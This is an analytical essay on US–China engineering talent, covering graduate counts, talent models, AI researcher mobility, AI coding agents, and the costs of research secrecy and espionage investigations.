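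Other writers give a lower headcount ratio, which is the number of one country's engineers, or engineering graduates, divided by another's. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts it at about eight for engineers and scientists together. Levine, a professor writing in The Hill, puts it at about seven. The Council on Competitiveness' *US vs. China Investments in Higher Education and Scientific Research* (2025) gives five for engineers and computer scientists. Most of the disagreement is about who counts as an engineer.

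### The figures of 2005

Americans had a similar argument 20 years ago. Many newspapers and politicians repeated the claim that in 2004 China produced 600,000 engineers, India 350,000 and the United States 70,000. Bill Gates, Newt Gingrich and Ted Kennedy all cited worrying statistics on the subject, as Riley (2005) reported in *Fears Of China And India Swamping U.S. Engineers Could Be Overblown*. Someone quoted a nine-to-one ratio on the House floor, according to Physics Today's *Subtle mistakes alter data regarding the true number of graduating engineers* (2006). The National Academies used the Chinese and US figures in a draft report, according to Normile and Xin's *Engineers Aim for a Quality Boost*.

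Gary Gereffi and Vivek Wadhwa of Duke University had a team of students check the numbers. The team contacted more than 200 universities in China and 100 in India, and found that the countries counted engineers differently. China had no standard definition of an engineer, and some provinces may have included motor mechanics. Nearly half of the Chinese degrees took two or three years, similar to an American associate's degree. The Chinese total also included computing, while the American total of 70,000 covered only accredited four-year engineering degrees.

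*Framing the Engineering Outsourcing Debate* (2005) counted four-year degrees in engineering, computer science and information technology, and found 351,537 in China and 137,437 in the United States. Removing short courses from the Chinese figure cuts the ratio from 8.6 to 5.0, and adding computing degrees to the American figure cuts it to 2.6, so the two errors had inflated the ratio by similar factors.

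The corrected figures were still rough. In *Where the Engineers Are*, a later article in Issues in Science and Technology, the Duke team gave two sets of Chinese data and called both suspect. Depending on the set, China had between 2.6 and 3.9 graduates for each American one by the middle of the decade.

The team also doubted the quality of the Chinese degrees. After 1999 the Chinese government ordered universities to expand, and engineering enrolment rose by more than 140 percent in five years. Over roughly the same period the number of technical schools fell from 4,098 to 2,884, and their staff fell by 24 percent, so classes became much larger. Companies told the researchers they felt comfortable hiring from only 10 to 15 Chinese universities. This evidence comes from interviews rather than tests of skill, but the companies had a financial reason to judge graduates accurately.

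Some specialists compared the scare to the missile gap, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does the US face an engineering gap?* The comparison is only partly fair, because the missile gap was imaginary, while China did have more engineering graduates and their number was growing fast. The Duke team expected the number to level off and perhaps fall, but it has roughly tripled since 2005.

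### The newest counts

The Chinese Education Ministry counted about 1.57 million undergraduate engineering graduates in 2022, according to Statista's *Number of undergraduate engineering graduates from Chinese higher education institutions* (2023). American universities awarded 117,332 bachelor's degrees in engineering in 2024, according to *STEM Talent* from NCSES, the US government's statistics office for science. On these figures, the ratio is about 13 to one, so ten to one would be an underestimate.

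But the Chinese figure again includes computer science. Another 121,836 Americans earned bachelor's degrees in computing in 2024, and adding them brings the ratio down to 6.6. The true ratio may be slightly higher, because the Chinese count is two years older. A deputy education minister said in 2023 that more than 6.7 million undergraduates were studying engineering, according to China Daily's *China has world's largest engineering education system* (2023), which suggests about 1.7 million graduates a year. So seven to one is a reasonable estimate for bachelor's degrees, and ten to one depends on counting computing graduates only on the Chinese side, a version of a mistake the Duke team corrected in 2005.

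Broader comparisons still include short courses, which was the other old mistake. In one popular comparison, China had 3.57 million graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2020 and the United States had 820,000, a ratio of about 4.4. The figures come from CSET's *The Global Distribution of STEM Graduates*, which counts everything from associate's degrees to doctorates, and the Chinese total includes a great many people from two- and three-year colleges.

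For the same year, NCSES's *International Comparisons of S&E Higher Education* gives a ratio of only 2.2 for first university degrees in science and engineering. That ratio understates China's advantage because it counts social and behavioural sciences as science, and these made up 44 percent of the American degrees but 13 percent of the Chinese ones.

| Graduates | China | United States | Ratio |
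|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, as newspapers reported them for 2004 | 600,000 | 70,000 | 8.6 |
| Four-year engineering and computing degrees, 2004 (Duke team) | 351,537 | 137,437 | 2.6 |
| Bachelor's degrees, with computing only in the Chinese figure | 1.57 million (2022) | 117,332 (2024) | 13.4 |
| Bachelor's degrees in engineering and computing | 1.57 million (2022) | 239,168 (2024) | 6.6 |
| STEM graduates at all levels, 2020 (CSET) | 3.57 million | 820,000 | 4.4 |
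| First degrees in science and engineering, 2020 (NCSES) | 1.98 million | 899,000 | 2.2 |
| Doctorates in engineering and computing (NCSES) | 30,121 (2022) | 15,071 (2023) | 2.0 |

The ratio falls as the degrees become more advanced. In China, 394,090 students started master's degrees in engineering in 2022, according to Statista's *Number of newly enrolled master's and doctor's degree students at public universities* (2023). American universities awarded about 145,000 master's degrees in engineering and computing in 2024. That is a ratio of 2.7 to one, though it compares people starting a degree with people finishing one.

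China awards twice as many doctorates as the United States in engineering and computing, but its lead is much smaller in science and engineering as a whole. In 2022 China awarded 53,400 science and engineering doctorates and the United States awarded 44,700, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026). *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives lower figures for the same year, 50,970 and 33,820, mostly because it leaves out social scientists.

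ITIF is more worried about growth than about the current gap. China's output of STEM doctorates has risen by about 9 percent a year since 2000, against 3 percent in the United States. Such trends are easy to extend too far. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021) projected that China would produce more than 77,000 STEM doctorates a year by 2025. Unless the projection covered more fields than ITIF's figure for 2022, China's output would have had to grow by half in three years.

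The quality of Chinese doctorates also varies less than the Duke team found for first degrees. About 45 percent of the doctorates came from the country's 42 most elite institutions, and about 20 percent came from local or private universities with lower standards, according to Axios' *China's STEM Ph.D. push* (2021).

All these figures count annual graduates, but a country's present capacity depends on how many engineers are already working. China had 17.7 million engineers in 2020, up from 5.2 million in 2000, according to a Bloomberg column quoted in Slashdot's *China's Engineer Dividend Is Paying Off Big Time*. About 10 million Americans worked in science and engineering occupations in 2024. The ratio of 1.8 understates China's lead in engineers, because the American figure includes biologists and economists. China's total still reflects decades of smaller graduating classes, and each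 year's graduates raise it.

The United States comes out ahead when the figures are adjusted for population. In 2020 it awarded 1,317 first degrees in science and engineering for every 100,000 people aged 20 to 34, about twice China's rate of 650. In 2005 the Duke team counted about 750 technology specialists produced per million people in the United States and 500 in China, according to eWeek. These rates are useful for comparing education systems, but a country's ability to staff a missile programme depends on its total number of engineers.

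### What extra people add to research

If China has seven or ten times as many new engineers, it does not follow that it will make seven or ten times as many discoveries. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, and the most promising problems attract people first. Economists usually model this by raising headcount to a power between 0 and 1:

*research output = constant × headcount^a*

If *a* is 0.5, ten times the people produce 3.2 times the output. If it is 0.75, they produce 5.6 times. The lower ratios from the counts above matter correspondingly less:

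| Headcount ratio | Output ratio if *a* = 0.5 | Output ratio if *a* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 6.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 4.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

This model assumes that the two countries' researchers are equally good, have equally good equipment, work on the same mix of problems and learn nothing from each other. The last assumption is false, since researchers read foreign papers and copy foreign products. An advantage in discoveries would therefore give either country a smaller lead than the table suggests. Nobody knows the right value of *a*, and it probably differs between fields.

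Diminishing returns apply to research in general. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They attributed this to ideas becoming harder to find. That is a different cause from duplication, but with either one, a country gets less than it might expect from hiring more people.

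Most engineers, however, do not do research. Eremenko and Srivastava were writing about companies that make turbines, compressors and cooling equipment, where engineers adapt products to each customer's requirements and check that they meet regulations. Each new factory needs its own engineers, even if earlier factories have solved all the interesting problems. For this kind of work *a* is close to 1, and a country with seven times as many engineers could do about seven times as much. The headcount ratio is therefore a better guide to how fast China can build power stations than to which country will invent the next important technology.

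### How much better the best engineers would be

Perhaps only the very best people matter for a breakthrough, and a larger country will have better ones. As a simple model, suppose that talent follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights. The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the mean. The best person in a random group of 100,000 will on average be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 4.9 in a group of a million.

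Having ten times as many people raises the level of the best by about half a standard deviation. On an IQ scale that is about seven points, which few people would notice in conversation. The gain is small because the bell curve falls so steeply at its edge that each further step up requires many more people.

A large project needs more than one brilliant person, so it may be more useful to count everyone above a high bar. In a group of a million, about 32 people are more than four standard deviations above the mean, compared with about three in a group of 100,000. By this count, the larger country has its full ten-to-one advantage. But a small difference in averages would cancel it. The smaller country would also have 32 people above the bar if its average were about 0.6 standard deviations higher. With a headcount ratio of 4.4, a difference of only about 0.4 would be enough.

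The higher the bar, the smaller the difference in average ability needed to offset a ten-to-one disadvantage in numbers. If the bar is three standard deviations above the larger country's average, the smaller country's average would need to be about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the larger country's. If the bar is two standard deviations above, the difference would need to be about 1.25. Better education is therefore a good substitute for numbers if a country needs a few hundred exceptional people, but a poor one if it needs a hundred thousand competent ones.

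Some evidence on the real difference comes from a computer science exam that Prashant Loyalka and colleagues gave to final-year students in several countries, with results published in 2019. The Americans outscored the Chinese by roughly 0.8 standard deviations, and the researchers found that high-scoring foreign students did not explain the gap. Taken literally, this would more than cancel a ten-to-one ratio at four standard deviations. But exam results are weak evidence of originality, and a gap between average students may not extend to the far end of the curve.

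The model also assumes that talent is a single quantity with the same spread in both countries and, less plausibly, that engineers are a random sample of each country's population. In 2020 engineering and computing accounted for 33 percent of first degrees in China and 13 percent in the United States. If the most gifted young people become engineers in both countries, China's extra graduates are mainly less talented, and its advantage at the top is closer to the ratio of the two populations, about four to one. If gifted Americans become bankers instead, China's advantage is larger than four to one.

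Achievement may also be much more unequal than talent. Suppose that only a quarter as many people reach each doubled level of output, which is roughly how citations are distributed among the most-cited scientific papers. The best of a million people would then produce about 3.2 times as much as the best of 100,000. That is a far larger advantage than seven IQ points, but there is no agreement on which curve describes engineers.

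### The ten-times engineer

Software companies make their own ten-to-one claim, that one excellent engineer is worth ten average ones. If so, a country with the best engineers might not need to worry about how many it has. The usual evidence is an experiment that Harold Sackman and two colleagues published in 1968. They tested whether programmers worked faster using a computer interactively than handing in their programs and waiting for the results.

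Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one to solve algebra problems and one to find a way through a maze. The differences between individuals were far larger than the difference between the two ways of working. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to one. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks put the average productivity ratio between the best and worst programmers at about ten to one, and people kept using that figure.

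Critics later pointed out that the 28 programmers had worked under different conditions. Some had used the computer interactively and others had not, and some had used a low-level language that made the job slower. Steve McConnell, who has written several books on managing software projects, concluded that a difference of more than ten to one remained after allowing for these faults. Lutz Prechelt, a German computer scientist, thought it was a mistake to compare the single best and worst people, because the gap grows as more people take part. He collected data from many later experiments and compared the slower participants as a group with the faster ones. The ratios were mostly between about two and four.

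Even ten to one would not support the popular claim, because Sackman compared the best programmer with the worst, not with the average. If the average programmer is midway between them in proportional terms, the best is only about 3.2 times as fast as the average, or 5.3 times using Sackman's original ratio of 28 to one. But these experiments measured how quickly people did a set task. They did not measure the value of an engineer who sees that a project is pointless, which can save a year of other people's work.

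Even if an excellent engineer does the work of ten average ones, that would not help the United States much, because China has excellent engineers too. If China has a million engineers and 1 percent of them are excellent, it has the equivalent of 1.09 million average engineers. If the United States had 100,000 engineers and all of them were excellent, it would have the equivalent of one million and still be behind. If China had 4.4 times as many engineers as the United States, about 42 percent of American engineers would have to be excellent to match China's total. The ten-to-one argument works only for problems that no number of average engineers can solve, because then the other 99 percent of China's engineers add nothing.

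Frontier research may be partly like this, but even there few people are irreplaceable. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after 112 star life scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent. The decline was lasting but too small to halt a field.

### Jeffrey Ding's case for broad skill

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it through the whole economy. This takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to particular industries. He therefore thinks both sides of the argument about brilliant inventors are focusing on the wrong thing.

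Ding's best example is the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemistry, which many historians regard as the most advanced science-based industry of the time. The United States was behind Germany in science but trained many more mechanical engineers, who spread the use of machine tools and standard parts across many industries. The United States, rather than Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economic power. A century later, Japan won large shares of the memory chip and consumer electronics markets, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. Ding attributes its failure to do so partly to the slower spread of computing in Japan and its weaker training in software.

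Three or four historical cases cannot prove a theory, and each has other possible explanations. The United States had a continent's natural resources and a far larger home market than Germany, and Japan had a property crash. But Ding's account fits the evidence better than the idea that the first country to invent a technology automatically benefits most.

Ding has been sceptical that China will win because it has so many ordinary engineers. He found that China scored much better on measures of invention than on measures of how widely its businesses used new technology. He also counted the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, as a rough test of where a student could get a decent AI education. China had about 30 and the United States about 160. This measure may understate Chinese teaching, because a university can train competent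 AI engineers even if its staff don't publish at international conferences. The count is also several years old, and Chinese universities have expanded their AI courses since.

Ding's argument also changes the meaning of the Duke correction. Gereffi and Wadhwa were right that Americans don't usually call someone with a two-year qualification an engineer. But when they surveyed 58 American companies that sent engineering work abroad, 40 percent said they hired people with two- or three-year degrees. If broad skill matters most, these graduates belong in the comparison, and the ratio of 4.4 for all STEM graduates is more relevant than the ratio for doctorates. About 18 million of the 37 million STEM workers in the United States also lack a bachelor's degree, and many of them are technicians and skilled tradespeople.

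### Where AI researchers train and work

A count of graduates shows how many engineers a country has only if they stay where they studied, and in AI many leave. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, traced the careers of researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. About 47 percent had earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States. The Bloomberg column on Slashdot cites the same figures.

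That is a ratio of 2.6 in China's favour. It is a useful check on the models because it counts good researchers directly. China's advantage among them is much smaller than its advantage in bachelor's degrees, which suggests that many of the extra graduates do not reach this level. But China is still ahead, whereas the exam results suggested that America would be. One conference in one field is a narrow test, and AI may attract a larger share of China's best students than other subjects do.

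The United States did far better as an employer. In 2022 American institutions employed about 42 percent of these researchers and Chinese institutions 28 percent. Much of the American advantage consisted of people from China. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that about 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees in China. Without them the American share would have been about 26 percent, slightly below China's. If they had all worked in China instead, China's share would have been 44 percent.

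Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, presented the 38 percent as a danger because Chinese intelligence services can pressure Chinese citizens abroad. He also listed talent among China's weaknesses. Both points can be true, since the researchers who might be a security risk to the United States are also talent China has lost. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* treats the contest as one between systems, which fits this evidence better than comparing two fixed populations.

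In 2024 students on temporary visas earned 54 percent of American doctorates in engineering and 61 percent of those in computing. China awards about twice as many doctorates in these fields as the United States, and nearly five times as many if these students are left out of the American count. But most of them should be counted, because most stay in the United States. About 84 percent of Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering were still in the country five years later, and about the same share were there after ten. Among engineers with doctorates working in the United States in 2023, 58 percent were born abroad.

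China is relying less on sending people abroad to learn. In 2019 American institutions employed 59 percent of MacroPolo's top researchers and Chinese institutions employed 11 percent, but China's share more than doubled over the next three years. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. The United States cannot attract researchers who see no reason to leave China, and it will keep fewer of those who do come if it makes visas harder to get.

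### When AI agents write most of the code

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so it is less clear what a count of engineers measures. Eremenko and Srivastava say that an agent can already perform at the level of a junior engineer, and that repetitive tasks suited to agents take up 40 to 60 percent of an engineer's day. If agents did all of these tasks, each engineer would have time for 1.7 to 2.5 times as much of the remaining work.

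This is a large gain, but it would not cancel China's advantage in numbers. To make up for a headcount ratio of 6.6, agents would have to take over about 85 percent of American engineers' work while Chinese engineers used no agents. But Chinese companies have capable models of their own and give many of them away. If both countries' engineers become twice as productive, the ratio does not change.

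Agents could have a larger effect by replacing engineers than by helping them, because the number of agents a country can run depends on its computing power. Suppose that research output is the number of researchers multiplied by computing power, each raised to the power 0.5, and that China has ten times as many researchers as the United States but a fifth of the computing power. China would produce about 1.4 times as much research as the United States. If agents then did more of the work, so that the exponent on researchers fell to 0.25 and the exponent on computing power rose to 0.75, China would produce only about half as much as the United States, even with the same researchers and computing power in both countries.

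The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real powers. But the direction is probably right for software and AI research, where an agent can do a whole task on a computer. It is less clearly right for the factories and power grids that Eremenko and Srivastava care about. An agent can choose the parts for a cooling system, but somebody still has to visit the building to diagnose a fault. China's engineers are likely to keep more of their value in this kind of work, and much of a country's military strength depends on it.

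People also have to check what the agents produce. Eremenko and Srivastava recommend that a human engineer review and sign off every AI-generated design. If companies follow this advice, their limit will be how many experienced engineers they have, not how many graduates they can hire. But experienced engineers learned their judgement by doing the junior work that agents are taking over. China's large graduating classes could give it more reviewers in 15 years, but only if employers still hire and train graduates when an agent could do their first few years of work more cheaply.

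## Secrecy against broad participation in research

A country with fewer engineers than its rival can make up part of the difference by recruiting foreign researchers and building on work that other countries publish. But those researchers can take knowledge home, and the rival's own researchers can read the same journals. The problem is especially awkward for the United States because China is both its main technological rival and one of its largest sources of foreign scientists.

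### What secrecy gains and what it costs

A rival can copy a published result in the time it takes to repeat the work, but if the laboratory keeps the result secret, the rival has to discover it independently or steal it. Secrecy gains the laboratory the extra time this takes, which is small if the rival was about to make the discovery anyway. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way for strangers to exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reinvented it in 1977 and made it public. GCHQ did not disclose Cocks's work until 1997, but its lead had lasted only four years, and it had made little use of the idea.

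The MIT researchers spent their time on a problem that GCHQ had already solved. Secrecy also kept the method from people outside GCHQ who might have seen its value sooner. The method later protected payments on the internet, a use that an intelligence agency had no reason to look for in 1973.

Mistakes last longer when few people can check them. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe reached the opposite conclusion in early 1941, probably because his graphite contained impurities, and Germany's reactor programme came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's paper would have exposed the error. Historians disagree about how much the error delayed Germany, which had other reasons for not building a bomb. American secrecy probably contributed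 to the delay, but German secrecy also contributed, because few German scientists could check Bothe's figures.

Outsiders also find problems that insiders miss or prefer not to mention. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher but let the police listen in. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to keep the encryption and disable the police's access. When the government wanted a new standard cipher in 1997, it held an open competition instead. Fifteen teams from around the world entered, researchers spent three years attacking the designs, and a cipher by two Belgians won. The NSA later approved it for top secret documents.

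Ciphers are a favourable case for openness, because a good one stays secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A new method for breaking into computers, by contrast, loses much of its value once the targets know about it.

Whether secrecy is worth these drawbacks depends heavily on how quickly the rival would make the discovery alone. Suppose a rival needs three months to copy a published result and otherwise progresses as fast as the United States. Suppose also that permanent secrecy slows American research by 10 percent, so the United States loses 1.2 months of its lead every year.

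| Time the rival needs to find a result alone | Lead that secrecy adds at first | Years until a 10 percent slowdown cancels it | Years until a 3 percent slowdown cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 2.5 | 8 |
| 12 months | 9 months | 7.5 | 25 |
| 36 months | 33 months | 27.5 | 92 |

Secrecy does more harm than good in the top row and more good than harm in the bottom row. Chinese AI models are about four to eight months behind American ones, which is close to the top row, though China would fall further behind if it could no longer copy American work. The slowdown figures are invented. Temporary secrecy also does much less harm than permanent secrecy. For example, a company that keeps a software flaw secret until it has fixed it gets most of the benefit with hardly any of the harm.

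The table is also accurate only if a rival can repeat a result by reading about it, which is often not the case. In the 2000s, American weapons laboratories needed to make more Fogbank, a classified material in some nuclear warheads, but they had kept few records and most of the people who had made it had retired. They took years to discover that the old process had relied on an impurity that nobody had known was important. A foreign spy with the same documents would have done no better. When most of the know-how is unwritten, hiding papers achieves little, and where the skilled people work matters more.

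Restrictions on those people can backfire. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, called the US government's treatment of Qian Xuesen "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government took away his security clearance because it suspected him of communism. It kept him in the country for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its first missiles.

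Secrecy harms research least when nearly everyone who could contribute already works on the project. The Manhattan Project recruited many of the best physicists in the United States and Britain, including refugees from Germany, Italy and Hungary, and let them talk fairly freely to one another at Los Alamos. AI researchers are spread over many more companies and countries. Since over a third of the top researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China, a rule that excluded Chinese nationals would probably harm AI research more than secrecy harmed the Manhattan Project.

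### From the Corson report to the JASON report

American policy on open research dates mostly from the early 1980s, when officials feared that Soviet scientists were learning too much at American universities and conferences. In August 1982, just before an optics conference in San Diego, researchers withdrew about 100 papers because the Pentagon objected, although none contained classified information.

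The National Academies published a study of the problem the following month. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, led the panel, which heard classified evidence. It concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but that very little of it came from universities or open scientific communication. The panel preferred to protect the country by "accomplishment", which meant doing better research than the Soviet Union. It thought the government should restrict unclassified university research only if four conditions all applied:

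1. The technology was developing rapidly, and could move quickly from basic science to use.
2. It had direct military applications, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
3. It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

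AI research fails the fourth condition more often than the others. AI develops rapidly, has military uses and could help a rival soon, but Chinese laboratories discover many of the same methods and publish them.

In September 1985 President Reagan turned the panel's main idea into National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security requires control, the government should classify the research. This gives researchers a fairly clear choice between open and secret work, with no large category in between where they have to guess what they may say. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed that the policy still applied in November 2001,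 weeks after the attacks of 11 September.

NSDD-189 protects less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It is a presidential directive, so a president can withdraw it without asking Congress. It covers research results but barely addresses which foreigners may take part in research. It also excludes proprietary research, and much of the most advanced AI research now happens in companies that keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a university that can publish freely may still be unable to find out how the best models work.

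In 2019 the National Science Foundation asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government and hold security clearances, whether the old policy, NSDD-189, still made sense for China. JASON found cases of researchers hiding foreign jobs, money and commitments, but could not establish how large the problem was. It recommended keeping the policy and avoiding new restrictions on unclassified work. It argued that researchers should disclose their foreign ties, and that universities and funding agencies should treat a failure to disclose as a breach of research integrity, much like other scientific misconduct.

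This was a sensible way to deal with hidden conflicts of interest, though it would not stop a spy willing to lie on the form. When JASON reported, the Justice Department was already bringing criminal charges over some of the same failures.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

The best evidence on how secrecy affects invention comes from a much larger programme. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the orders that the US Patent Office issued during the Second World War to stop inventors from disclosing their inventions. From July 1940 the office could issue one whenever publication might harm "the public safety or defense". Officials from four wartime agencies reviewed the applications, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order. Inventors could not appeal and, from 1941, risked up to two years in prison for disclosure.

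The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one patent application in 25. At the height of the war, it kept secret more than half of the applications in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted almost all the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison between secret and ordinary patents would be misleading. Gross instead used the programme's sudden end, which meant that an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared each secret patent with others from the same field and year, then checked whether the difference changed with the length of secrecy. Gross also compared the secret patents with ones that officials had reviewed but decided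 not to restrict.

Among inventors without wartime research contracts, longer secrecy meant less follow-on work. Their secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time than those from 1940, were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited at least once. Most of the difference came from citing inventions filed three or four years later, and it then faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed or prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without making people permanently forget the original ideas.

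The orders also changed what firms worked on. Firms with a high share of secret applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without a government customer reacted most. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but in 1944 and 1946 almost none of the terms from secret patents did.

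Firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because large firms, which can rely on trade secrets more easily, reacted less than small ones. The citation records also begin only in 1947, so they miss any earlier follow-on work. The evidence is still unusually good for this subject, because the end of the war, rather than anything about the inventions, determined when most of the secrecy ended.

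Gross found no detectable loss of citations for government research contractors. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with other trusted people who needed it, so one explanation is that secrecy does much less harm when many cleared researchers can share the work. But contractors also had a customer who wanted their inventions, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of these two advantages.

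The programme did keep information from the public. New technical words from secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. This is weaker evidence that the orders kept information from foreign governments, which could obtain unpublished information through spies. In December 1944, Julius Rosenberg gave Soviet intelligence a working proximity fuze, one of the most closely guarded American devices of the war.

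Officials now use this power sparingly. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. At this rate the harms that Gross found are probably small for the country as a whole, though not for the inventors affected.

The First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed it provide some evidence on how losing foreign contacts affects research. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that attracted Nobel Prize nominations.

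### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, and formally ended it on 23 February 2022. Under the initiative, the department charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Many of these cases concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than spying. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, with hiding such ties from the Energy Department, but dropped the case a year later after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose them.

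In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) found "very little, if any evidence" that the programme had uncovered actual transfers of trade secrets. Thorp edits the *Science* journals and was speaking for a community that the prosecutions had frightened. The criticism is fair for most of the academic cases but too broad for the whole initiative, since in November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of conspiring to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation.

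In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most American academic research in medicine, also began asking universities about hundreds of scientists, largely over undeclared foreign support. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved 214 scientists at no fewer than 93 institutions, and about 90 percent of those cases concerned China. Some of the scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

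*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured what happened to researchers who might have felt threatened. It compared two groups of American life scientists that had been on similar trends: 35,140 who had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked only with people in other foreign countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators published 2.1 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected, and citations to their biomedical work fell by about 10 percent. The losses were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese collaboration, and among researchers of Asian descent.

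The decline began in 2019, before China closed its borders in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain its start. The fall in citations is harder to interpret because papers with Chinese co-authors may attract more citations from China, in which case a scientist who stopped writing them would lose citations without doing worse research. The fall in the number of papers is a safer measure, and it is small, though joint projects take years to reach publication and the study ended in 2021.

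Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, who described losing NIH money, Chinese students and collaborators. Several no longer wanted to start projects with people in China. This helps explain how a few investigations could affect so many people. The study included about 160 scientists with Chinese collaborators for each of the 214 scientists in the disclosed cases.

Fields more affected by the investigations also grew more slowly in both countries, so China seems to have lost something as well. A supporter of the investigations could accept an American loss if China's was larger, but the study does not establish which country lost more.

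The evidence on departures is less precise. Jia and colleagues found suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese collaborators became more likely to leave the United States. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traced the addresses on 2.3 million papers and found a steady increase in the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning to China, which probably has several causes, including better pay and laboratories there. The study also surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin scientists at American universities. In the journal version, 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and many who think about leaving never do. Even so, it is a problem for a government that funds research if many of its grant holders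 don't want to apply again.

Critics of the China Initiative have also used a much weaker piece of evidence. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States and found that nearly half had been in their posts for seven years or less. The study presented this as a sign that tensions had driven out more experienced professors. But it also found that the total had been growing by about 10 percent a year. At that rate the number almost doubles in seven years, so nearly half would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left.

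*Pandora's Box* records that Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH director, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate of the benefits. Fear of investigation may have led some researchers to decline a Chinese contract or keep a secret, and those successes would be invisible. The measured harms are therefore a reason to target such programmes more narrowly, but they do not prove that every investigation was a mistake.

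### What thieves have taken

Quaggin's *China willing to 'buy' or 'steal' US tech to get ahead* describes a congressional hearing at which lawmakers and experts accused China of stealing whatever AI technology it could not buy. They also warned that American immigration and research policies might be holding back innovation.

The clearest AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology, including how its data centres operate. Mahmood quotes a message about Google's computing platform in which Ding told a Chinese chat group that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

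Companies can distill a competitor's model without help from an insider. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and that one company, MiniMax, was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, but it was the only party able to count the accounts. Keeping research papers secret would not have prevented the distillation, because the companies were learning from a product that Anthropic sold to the public.

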